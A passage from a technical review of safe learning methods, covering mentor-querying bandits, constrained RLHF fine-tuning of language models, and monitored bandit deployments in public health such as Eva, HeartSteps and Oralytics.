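Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that even with this assumption, a learner whose number of queries is sublinear is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. Suppose the contexts divide into 10,000 sections, each with its own correct action, and the learner has asked about hardly any of them. With $L=1$, each wrong action in their construction adds an average risk of 0.0025 percent. Over a million rounds, a learner that guesses is wrong about half the time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 4 in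 a million.

The mentor's policy must therefore belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A class with finite VC dimension is simple enough if the contexts come from distributions that don't concentrate too heavily in one place. The VC dimension is the largest number of contexts on which the policies in the class can produce every pattern of actions.

The algorithm has two parts. The first limits the number of mistakes using Hedge, a standard method that gives each policy in the class a weight, queries the mentor in random rounds, and lowers the weight of policies that disagree with the mentor's answers. The second limits how bad each mistake can be. Before acting, the learner searches its earlier queries about unfamiliar cases for the nearest context in which the mentor chose the action Hedge now proposes. If that context is too far from the current one, the learner queries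 the mentor again.

With one feature, a million rounds and $L=1$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes about 100 mistakes that each add at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 0.01. In general, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of queries is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Over a million rounds, the learner makes about 100,000 queries with one feature and 720,000 with ten. With ten features, the learner would therefore query the mentor in most rounds, and the regret bound of 0.52 would still allow a large risk.

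The 2025 paper by Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues lowers these query figures to about 32,000 and 530,000, and bounds the extra risk by 0.03 and 0.53, respectively. It also extends from bandits to Markov decision processes in which an action can lead to a state the learner cannot leave. In that setting, which would cover patients who are treated repeatedly, the learner's total reward falls short of the mentor's by an amount that grows more slowly than $T$.

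| What must be available | Liaw and Plaut | Plaut, Zhu and Russell |
|---|---|---|
| For an unfamiliar context | A default with a known reward everywhere | A safe mentor who answers before the learner must act |
| Feedback | The reward after each commitment | The mentor's action after each query |
| Prior knowledge | A familiar case where the existing policy works, $L$ and the noise level | A learnable class that contains the mentor's policy |
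| Contexts | Independent draws from one distribution | Distributions that are not too concentrated or, for some classes, any sequence |

A regret guarantee relative to a mentor ensures only that the learner is about as safe as the mentor. If the mentor has a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe per round, a learner with zero regret still has a 63 percent chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

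### Smoothness and distance

Both methods fail if risk changes abruptly between similar cases. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar cancer risk. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, the record would have to represent the two sizes as very different, and its designer would need to know about the jump. If the record omits an enzyme deficiency, a patient who has it looks familiar, so the abstaining learner may commit and the other learner may not ask. The limit on the size of errors no longer holds for this patient.

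The mentor algorithm doesn't need to know $L$ or the full representation, but it needs exact distances to past cases. The 2025 paper compares this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, show why distances between a neural network's internal features are a poor substitute. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then used feature distance to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, because the classifier's training task didn't require it to learn features that separate dogs from cats. Choosing the most informative features helped, but the best choice for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others.

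Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, use a Bayesian learner instead of distances. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner assigns some probability to unfamiliar situations bringing a huge loss. After a long run of good rewards, the possible loss from a novel action therefore outweighs the small possible gain. The learner hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below, and also at random times that become rarer. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the learner eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all times, and that its own policy will not be the first to trigger any event that a sufficiently short program can detect.

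The theory uses a prior over all computable environments, which no computer can evaluate exactly. The mentor may also stay busy for a long time. If the learner discounts the future by 1 percent per step, each mentor session lasts about 230 steps. After a million steps, a session starts at random with a probability of 1 percent per step, so the mentor would still be in control about 70 percent of the time.

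### When doing nothing is dangerous

Abstaining is safe only if the default is harmless, and many problems have no harmless default. A patient with a severe infection may die without treatment. Even the clinic's standard dose has a track record only among patients who have received it, yet a learner that abstains relies on it for the patients least like them. If abstaining gave the same reward for every patient, even a negative one, the theory would still hold, because the clinic could subtract that reward from every reward. The problem arises when the default gets worse as cases become less familiar. The bound in the Cauchy example includes a loss of at most 1 for each of the 46,000 abstentions. If the reward for abstaining were 5 lower than the reward for committing in those cases, the loss would be 230,000.

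Both problems occurred with Waymo's self-driving taxis during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. The cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of a later hearing, reports that more than 1,500 of the cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. At least three directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires.

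Stopping is a safe default for one car on a quiet street, but not for hundreds of cars on roads that ambulances need. The theorems also limit the total number of queries over a run, but not how many arrive at once. A sudden change makes the same situation unfamiliar to every learner at the same time, so a mentor who can easily handle the average load may be unavailable when learners most need help. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark signals more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but it also leaves the cars to make more decisions in unusual situations.

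## Fine-tuning language models under safety constraints

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fine-tune language models, closely fits the bandit framing. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely. The prompt is the context, the whole answer is the action, and the language model is the policy because it assigns a probability to every possible answer. A refusal is usually the safe action, although it can do harm when someone urgently needs the information.

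### Learned rewards and costs

Nobody can score every answer by hand, so developers train a reward model to predict helpfulness and a cost model to predict harm. Both usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

If one answer scores 1 point higher than another, 73 percent of people should prefer it. With a learned reward $r$ and a learned cost $c$, the constrained problem is

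$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[D(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big]\le\tau .$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference.

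For the limit $\tau$ to be meaningful, the developer needs people to label single answers as safe or harmful, as well as compare answers. Comparisons alone do not show which score separates safe answers from harmful ones, because adding 5 points to the cost model's score for every answer to a prompt leaves its predictions for all comparisons unchanged.

### What the penalty does for coverage

The reward and cost models learn from answers that the reference policy, or something close to it, wrote. Their predictions can be badly wrong for other answers, and a policy that only maximizes predicted reward tends to find those errors. The KL penalty keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. Without a cost limit, the best policy is

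$$\pi(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta} .$$

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) considers the policy that maximizes expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from a reference policy. It shows that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, this policy gives any answer between $e^{-1/\beta}$ and $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference. With $\beta=1$ the range is 0.37 to 2.7, so no importance weight on the reference policy's data can exceed 2.7. With $\beta=0.1$ a weight could reach about 22,000, and the reference policy's coverage is then of little practical use.

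The penalty also keeps harmful answers possible. Suppose the clinic fine-tunes a model to answer patients' questions about the drug, and the reference model gives a harmful answer to some question 10 percent of the time. If the objective subtracts the cost $c$ with weight $\lambda$, the exponent becomes $(r-\lambda c)/\beta$. With equal rewards, a cost of 1 for the harmful answer and 0 for the others, and $\beta=0.1$, a weight of 0.24 lowers the harmful answer's probability to 1 percent, but no finite weight lowers it to zero.

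### Conversations and agents

The mapping treats each prompt as unaffected by earlier answers, but in a conversation, an answer influences what the user asks next. A patient could ask several questions whose answers are harmless separately but dangerous together, and a cost model that scores one answer at a time would not detect this. The same error occurred in the reminder example, where a bandit did not account for next week's response.

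The gap is wider when a language model works as an agent that edits files, sends messages or spends money. Its actions change the situation it faces next, and some are irreversible. Small risks also add up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2 percent chance of causing harm, the chance of harm at some point in the task is about 33 percent. A limit on the risk over a whole task calls for a constrained Markov decision process whose state includes the history.

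### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first work to combine RLHF with a separate safety constraint. Its method covers only single-turn conversations. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, and then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed more often on these separate rankings than on a single overall ranking. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the labels, and the labels set a cost of zero as the boundary between safe and harmful.

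Dai and colleagues wanted a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. This was hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. Their primal-dual method alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the price of cost:

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\big(\bar c_k-\tau\big),$$

where $\bar c_k$ is a moving average of the predicted costs. In the third round of training they used a limit of −3, a starting price of 1 and $\alpha=0.04$. An average cost of −1 would then raise the price by about 8 percent in one update.

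"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" describes three rounds of fine-tuning on Alpaca-7B, a small model that readily gave harmful answers. Before the later rounds, researchers searched for prompts that still drew harmful answers and added them to the training set. On the evaluation prompts, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08 to 2.45 percent, and human ratings of helpfulness rose. The method adjusted the weight on the penalty for harmful answers during training, which gave a better balance of helpfulness and harmlessness than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

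The human labels make this result more convincing than the cost model's scores would, since the cost models for the last two rounds misclassified about 15 percent of answers. However, some evaluation prompts came from the same searches that supplied training prompts, so the 2.45 percent is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. Limiting the average cost is also a weak constraint when scores have no upper bound. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 40 average −0.5, which meets a limit of zero.

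### Adding a confidence test

Safe RLHF gives no assurance that the finished model meets even the average limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a Seldonian test on held-out prompts and releases the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is below the limit. To make passing more likely, the method, called HC-RLHF, trains under a stricter constraint,

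$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[c]+K\,\hat{\mathbb{S}}[c]\le\tau,$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{S}}$ is the sample standard deviation. The factor $K$ is several times the usual allowance for sampling error, because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data.

The experiments used three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. In 30 trials with the smallest model, each with 1,000 training examples and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, every model passed the test and none was unsafe on a larger held-out set. If the trials were independent, 30 successes imply a failure rate below 9.5 percent at 95 percent confidence, just under the permitted 10 percent. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

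HC-RLHF's safety test has two weaknesses besides its reliance on the cost model. First, HC-RLHF trains the cost model only on comparisons, without the safety labels that Safe RLHF used, so the data do not determine what an average cost of zero means. Second, when a language model fails the test, the method returns no solution and counts this outcome as safe, although the developer may then go back to the base model. Unlike the clinic's fallback, which was a dose with a known record, the base model may often give harmful answers.

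### A fixed price and absolute labels

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adjustable price with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\lambda\max\big\{0,\ \mathbb{E}[c]-\tau\big\}.$$

If rewards lie between 0 and $R$, breaking the limit can gain at most $R$ in reward, so the best policy under this objective exceeds the limit by at most $R/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. The printed theorem also gives $R/\lambda$ for rewards between $-R$ and $R$, but the possible gain there is $2R$, so the bound should be $2R/\lambda$. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing an excess of at most 0.01 takes a penalty weight of 100. Pandit and colleagues use a moderate penalty without checking this condition, and gradient training may not find the best policy. The word "certifiable"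 in the paper's title refers to an average cost under an ideal optimizer.

Their other change was to train the cost model on safety labels alone, using 2,500 pairs of prompt and answer. They show that training on comparisons can push a safe answer's score above zero merely because the other answers are safer, and five answers to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels. On 1,000 answers from Safe RLHF, the older cost model classified 94 as safe, while the new one classified 786 as safe, of which experts confirmed 714. The older model rejected many harmless answers because they contained words such as "dangerous".

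On 120 new jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's training, the new method gave 106 safe answers and Safe RLHF gave 22. However, these scores came from the new method's own cost model, which had also been used to train its policy. Human judges saw a smaller difference. Over 1,172 prompts, including jailbreaks, they found the new method's answer more harmless in 58 percent of cases and Safe RLHF's in 39 percent.

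### Limiting the whole distribution of cost

An average hides rare, severe answers. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare the full distribution of costs with that of the reference policy. One distribution has first-order stochastic dominance over another if it is at least as high at every quantile, so the aim is for the reference's costs to dominate the new policy's. Their method, RAD, requires

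$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big\{0,\ Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big\}\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the cost at quantile $q$ and $w$ weights the quantiles. Putting all the weight on the highest quantiles targets the CVaR, the average cost in the worst cases. Because the constraint compares two policies, adding the same constant to all costs does not change it.

The formula is weaker than dominance because it adds up the improvements at quantiles where the new policy is better and ignores the quantiles where it is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference policy has a cost of 0, while the new policy's answers have a cost of −20 in 90 percent of cases and 50 in the rest. With equal weights, the left side is $0.9\times20=18$, which meets the requirement of 10 used in the experiments even though the worst tenth of answers has become much worse. The promised reduction in risk holds in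 full only if no quantile gets worse. Chittepu and colleagues expect such increases in cost to shrink during training but have not proved it. Putting all the weight on the tenth of answers with the highest costs would rule out the policy in this example.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B. The table shows four of the seven weightings. The first column of results gives the share of ordinary test answers that the cost model judged safe, which was 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent for the reference model. The other columns compare each version with Safe RLHF on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

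| Quantiles with most weight | Safe answers | HarmBench wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 92% | 38% | 22% | 40% |
| One quantile only | 88% | 40% | 29% | 32% |
| Highest only (CVaR) | 97% | 29% | 47% | 25% |
| Rising exponentially | 96% | 28% | 52% | 20% |

Two of the seven versions (the first two rows) produced fewer safe answers than Safe RLHF, although the paper calls the improvement consistent. The versions that emphasize the highest costs did better on both tests, but their lead on HarmBench is modest, and results varied by several points between training runs. Wins and losses also don't show how many answers were harmful, because the judge only picked the less harmful of two.

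### Choosing among a frozen model's answers

Retraining a model each time the cost limit changes is expensive. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the model unchanged and apply the price of cost when it answers. Their method, LARA, draws several answers from the reference model for each of a small set of calibration prompts. For any price $\lambda$, the best policy is proportional to

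$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\lambda c(x,y))/\beta},$$

and its average cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. A binary search therefore finds the lowest price that meets the limit. In use, the system can generate $N$ answers to each prompt and return the one with the highest $r-\lambda c$.

Picking the best of $N$ answers only approximates the policy in the formula, but in tests on Llama and Qwen models the calibrated penalty weight met the limit without giving up more helpfulness than necessary. This method was the most successful of those that leave the model unchanged, though Safe RLHF achieved a better balance. When GPT-4o-mini rated the answers, changing the penalty weight made little difference. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost models.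 Alternatively, the change in weight may have mostly affected features that only the cost models detect.

Selection also depends on how often the frozen model produces harmless answers. If half of its answers to a prompt are harmful, ten independent draws are all harmful only 0.1 percent of the time. If a jailbreak raises the harmful share to 95 percent, all ten are harmful 60 percent of the time, and in those cases no penalty on harm can make selection return a harmless answer.

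### Keeping every training policy safe

Primal-dual methods can violate the safety limit during training while the Lagrange multiplier is still adjusting. This matters if people see the model's answers during training, for example when evaluators read them or when a developer trains on live traffic. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including those run only to gather information.

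The method uses binary judgments from evaluators instead of a reward or cost model. The judgments are of three kinds: which of two answers is more helpful, which is more harmless, and whether a single answer is harmless enough. A known formula such as Bradley–Terry converts the share of evaluators who give each judgment into a difference in score. Under Bradley–Terry, if 60 percent of evaluators prefer one answer, the difference is $\ln(0.6/0.4)\approx0.41$.

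To find out which way to move, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction. It generates one answer with the old parameters and one with the new, using the same random seed, so that the answers differ only where the change matters. The comparisons over many directions give an estimate of the gradient. The algorithm then takes a step that increases

$$V_r(\theta)+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log m_i(\theta),$$

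where $V_r$ is average helpfulness and $m_i$ is the margin by which the policy meets safety limit $i$. The logarithm acts as a barrier, because its gradient is $\nabla m_i/m_i$. With $\eta=0.01$, a safety gradient has a weight of 0.1 when the margin is 0.10 and a weight of 10 when the margin is 0.001. The algorithm uses a lower confidence bound for each margin, which strengthens the barrier, and keeps the step short enough that no margin loses more than half its value.

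Under their assumptions, Chen and colleagues prove that with high probability every policy stays inside the limits throughout training, and that training approaches the best permitted policy. However, the guaranteed margin is tiny, at most $0.083\,\eta$ with one safety limit and about $0.00001\,\eta$ with three. Training must also start from a policy that already meets every limit, which would rule out strict limits for a reference model like the one in the RAD tests, which gave unsafe answers 45 percent of the time. Halving the permitted error in the final policy takes about 256 times as many judgments.

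The method was tested on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with only 8 parameters changed. By the algorithm's estimates, no policy in three runs broke the safety limit, and the helpfulness score rose from 2.39 to 2.74. A primal-dual method reached 2.94, but 43.5 percent of its policies broke the limit. Learned reward and cost models simulated the human judgments. With 256 simulated evaluators for each question and 300 updates, a full run used about 157 million judgments, far more than any developer could collect from people.

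The guarantee limits a policy's harmfulness only on average, so a policy can count as safe while it answers some prompts harmfully every time. This is true both of the theory, which allows conversation histories as states, and of the experiment, which used single prompts.

### How much data the penalty saves

In theory, the KL penalty also reduces the number of samples needed for learning. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) proved that, when the reference policy covers the answers well and the permitted error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, this number grows as $1/\varepsilon$ instead of the usual $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 would require 100 samples instead of 10,000.

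The later results need no deliberate exploration. In the clinic, a learner that always picks the dose with the best estimate may never try the new dose. A KL-regularized policy keeps trying every answer the reference model could give, so it can rely on its current estimates without an optimistic bonus. This approach is called greedy sampling. Wu and colleagues prove that its regret grows only as $\log T$ when people compare answers, even if their preferences do not follow any reward score, though the bound still includes the eluder dimension.

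Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, remove this factor. For a finite class of $N$ reward models that contains the true one, they bound regret by order

$$\frac1\beta\,e^{2/\beta}\,\log T\,\log\frac{NT}{\delta}.$$

The loss in each round is at most $1/\beta$ times the average squared error of the reward model. The probabilities that any two candidate policies assign to the same answer differ by a factor of at most $e^{2/\beta}$, so data from past policies also limit the model's error on the current policy's answers. That error falls roughly as $1/t$ after $t$ rounds, so the total loss over $T$ rounds grows at most roughly as $\log T$.

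The exponential factor matters in practice because the terms in $\beta$ multiply to about 7 at $\beta=1$ and to about 5 billion at $\beta=0.1$. The bounds for optimistic exploration are therefore better when the penalty is weak. Regret compares the learner with the best penalized policy, so a strong penalty also makes the problem easier by keeping that target close to the reference. These theorems do not include a cost limit, and the steady exploration they rely on includes any harmful answers the reference can give.

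### New and adversarial prompts

A guarantee based on a learned cost model is only as reliable as the model. In tests by Pandit and colleagues, the cost model passed 898 of 1,000 answers from their own policy, but experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. A statistical test based on this cost model would count none of the 56 as harmful.

An average over prompts also fails when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose the clinic's model answers 0.1 percent of ordinary prompts harmfully and half of adversarial ones. If 1 percent of the test prompts are adversarial, the overall rate is 0.6 percent. If a jailbreak spreads online and 30 percent of prompts become adversarial, the rate rises to 15 percent, although the model has not changed. Attackers can also retry, so a prompt that works only 1 percent of the time will probably work within 100 independent attempts.

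HC-RLHF's guarantee assumes that the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and its paper leaves changing prompts to future work. LARA's calibration has the same weakness. Its suggested remedy is to recalculate the penalty weight on resampled calibration prompts and use a high value from the results. This protects against an unlucky sample, but resampling cannot produce a kind of prompt that the sample lacks. Distributionally robust optimization could guard against a known kind of attack becoming more common. In the clinic's example, it would have to allow for a thirtyfold increase, and it would still not cover an attack that is missing from the data. People's judgments can also shift, since new evaluators may draw the line between safe and harmful differently.

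The remedies so far reduce harm but do not guarantee a limit on it. Searching for successful attacks between training rounds helped Safe RLHF, but only against attacks the researchers could find or imagine. Chittepu and colleagues gained a modest lead on HarmBench by emphasizing the highest costs. Training on absolute labels made the cost model less sensitive to harmless words. Dai and colleagues also recommend checking the prompt before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it. These checks can catch errors that training missed, provided they do not miss the same errors as the cost model.

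A developer who wants a bound on actual harm can have people label the final model's answers to randomly drawn prompts. If the labels are right and none of 3,000 answers is harmful, the rate of harmful answers is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. The bound would apply only to prompts like those tested, so the developer would have to repeat the labeling for each new kind of attack.

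## Running and monitoring a learner in health care and public health

A deployed learner can fail because a server runs out of memory or a treatment goes to the wrong person, and regret bounds don't cover either fault. Teams that have run bandits on real people have relied mostly on limits built into the software and on staff who could step in.

### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece could test only about one arriving household in six for COVID-19. From August 6 to November 1, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. In *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues treat the task as a contextual bandit with delayed results and changing infection rates. The context was each traveller's origin, age and gender, taken from a form submitted a day before arrival. The goal was to find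 as many asymptomatic infected travellers as possible.

Eva grouped travellers into types, mostly by country, and discarded results older than about two weeks. That left some 67,000 results at a time. With about 2 positives per 1,000 tests, there were roughly 130 positives spread over about 170 countries, far too few to estimate each country separately. Eva therefore pulled each type's observed rate $\bar p_k$ toward the average rate $p_0$:

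$$\hat p_k=\frac{S_0}{S_0+n_k}\,p_0+\frac{n_k}{S_0+n_k}\,\bar p_k,$$

where $n_k$ is the number of tests for that type and $S_0$ is the weight of the average, counted in tests. If $S_0=200$ and $p_0$ is 0.2 percent, one positive among 50 travellers gives an estimate of 0.56 percent instead of 2 percent.

The simple formula was a safeguard because officials could check it. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues added one invented positive case from one country to the data of a more complex model. The model's estimate fell by 81 percent for a second country and rose by 504 percent for a third.

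Each type's priority for testing depended on its estimated infection rate and on the uncertainty of that estimate. Laboratories took up to two days to return results, and an ordinary bandit would keep sending tests to the same uncertain types in the meantime. Eva avoided this by reducing a type's uncertainty as soon as it assigned that type a test, as if the expected result had already arrived.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have in August and September, and 1.36 times as many in October, when there were more tests per traveller. Policies that targeted countries by their published cases, deaths or positive test rates would have done better than random testing, but Eva still found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as they would have in the peak season. These estimates use inverse propensity weighting, since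 no port tested travellers at random for comparison. Scimex's *We could improve COVID-19 border control with machine learning* (2021) gives the same figures for the version published in *Nature*.

Eva could not exceed the test budget that officials had set for each port. It also suggested countries whose travellers should have to show a negative test before arrival, but officials made the decision. This requirement cut travel from the affected countries by about 39 percent.

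### HeartSteps

The first HeartSteps trial had no learner. The app suggested a walk with a fixed probability of 0.30 at each of five times a day. According to *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018), the effect of the suggestions was no longer detectable by day 29 of the 42-day trial. This fading is one reason the later learner kept track of recent messages.

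The second and third trials used the learner that subtracts an estimate of delayed harm. They enrolled people with mildly raised blood pressure, for 90 days in the second trial and 270 in the third. For the first week, each person received suggestions at fixed probabilities. *Did we personalize?* (2023), which covers 91 users, gives the reward as the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) warns that too many suggestions can burden people until they stop using the app. The learner kept the probability of a suggestion away from 0 and 1 so that it would keep collecting data, in every situation, on both sending a suggestion and not sending one.

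Software faults limited what the HeartSteps team could learn about its separate algorithm for messages that interrupt long periods of sitting. *Evaluation of the HeartSteps Online Sampling Algorithm* (2025) could use data from only 38 people in the second trial and 44 in the third, after excluding 12 for technological problems. A data-storage problem also made it hard to judge how well the algorithm had worked.

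### Oralytics

The reward design for Oralytics, a tooth-brushing app, includes a penalty for sending too many messages. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the app's main trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants. Twice a day for 70 days, a Thompson sampling bandit decided whether to send each person a prompt. It used one model for everyone and updated it every Sunday.

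Ordinary Thompson sampling would send a prompt with a probability equal to the current estimated chance that prompting is better. When prompting makes no difference, that probability can settle at any value, so a repeat of the trial could prompt people at very different rates. Oralytics instead set the probability with a smooth curve, which makes the probabilities more repeatable and keeps them between fixed limits.

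The trial used the learner for every participant, so it had no comparison group. Trella and colleagues instead tested whether the learner's findings could have arisen by chance. They simulated the trial 500 times with prompts that had no benefit in a given situation, and compared the results with the real trial. The real learner had found that prompts helped in the evening if the person had been brushing poorly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It had also found that prompts did not help in the morning if the person was already brushing well and using the app. In a third situation, the learner's estimates of the benefit rose steadily during the trial, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance.

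### Medication and exercise messages

Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, report on REINFORCE, a trial with 60 diabetes patients. For six months, a contextual bandit chose a daily text for each of 29 patients from 128 prewritten messages. The other 31 got no such messages. Electronic pill bottles recorded whether patients took their medication.

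Adherence averaged 74.3 percent with the messages and 67.7 percent without. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the gap was 13.6 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.7 to 27.1). The evidence is weak because the unadjusted gap is only 6.6 points, with an interval of about −9 to 22 given how much adherence varied between patients. The trial also cannot show that learning helped, as Lauffenburger and colleagues acknowledge, because no group received the same texts without personalization.

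DIAMANTE, the subject of *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, is better designed to answer that question. It compares texts chosen by a learner with texts chosen at random and with a weekly message about mood. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning* did something similar on a much larger scale, analyzing 7,711 participants. The table shows how much average daily steps rose from their level in the month before the trial.

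| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 390 | 289 |
| Random messages | 467 | 353 |
| Fixed messages | 440 | 354 |
| Messages chosen by the learner | 676 | 490 |

Choosing messages with a learning algorithm instead of at random added about 209 steps a day in the first month but only 137 in the second. This is better evidence that learning helps than REINFORCE provides, but the gain is small.

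### Protection by design

The four main deployments used uncertainty to decide where to explore and relied on their design for safety. None of them used a confidence set to limit harm.

| Deployment | Decision | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | Which travellers to test | Test budgets at each port; officials set the travel rules |
| HeartSteps | Whether to suggest a walk | At most five suggestions a day; limits on probabilities |
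| Oralytics | Whether to send a prompt | At most two prompts a day; limits on probabilities; a stored schedule for outages |
| REINFORCE | Which text to send | One text a day from a prewritten list |

Bastani and colleagues proved that, as the number of types grows, one extra positive case cannot lower any type's estimate. This guarantee covers the stability of the estimates, not the number of infections missed.

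### Before launch

A team should simulate the learner before anyone depends on it. For Oralytics, Trella and colleagues had 28 days of data from 32 people, none of whom had received prompts. They could learn from the data how people brush, but they had to assume the effect of a prompt. A simulation with assumed effects can test whether a learner works across a range of possible effects, but it cannot predict which effect will occur. The clinic should therefore simulate a new dose with adverse-event rates of both 0.06 and 0.20, and include late outcomes and missing records.

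A simulator can also become outdated. For example, the first HeartSteps trial enrolled healthy adults, but the later ones enrolled people with raised blood pressure and used a different activity tracker. *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)* proposes simulators that the team keeps improving between trials. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) first trains its simulator on the ordinary activity of about 1,500 people from a separate research programme, then refines it with data from the much smaller HeartSteps trials.

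The team also has to choose the fallbacks in advance. Each morning, Oralytics made a schedule for the next 70 days and stored it on the participant's phone. If the server failed, the phone followed the last schedule it had received. If the learner could not make a schedule, the system chose each prompt by coin toss. If data were damaged, the learner left them out of its update.

Publicly funded trials in the United States have to register their design beforehand, and improvised changes make a trial hard to repeat. Before launch, the clinic should therefore write down what will make the trial stop, who can stop it, and that patients will then receive the standard dose.

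### Fidelity monitoring and its incidents

In *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials*, Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) define algorithm fidelity as the requirement that an algorithm protect participants and keep the data scientifically useful. They sort problems by urgency. A red problem harms participants' experience or the data and needs immediate attention. A yellow problem stops the algorithm from learning or personalizing, but a fallback can run while engineers fix it. A green problem only needs to be recorded so that later analyses can account for it.

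Trella, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, report how this worked in Oralytics and in MiWaves, a 30-day trial of an app to reduce cannabis use with 122 participants. In neither trial did the checks find that the algorithm had sent an unreasonable number of prompts. The problems that did occur were mostly ordinary software faults:

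| Trial | Incident | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Oralytics | The learner's server went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 and 24 people | Phones used their stored schedules |
| Oralytics | As enrolment grew, the learner made too many data requests and another component began to ignore them | The learner skipped the missing data; engineers made requests more efficient |
| Oralytics | Some phones received blank schedules because a component did not wait long enough | Staff noticed, and engineers fixed it the next business day |
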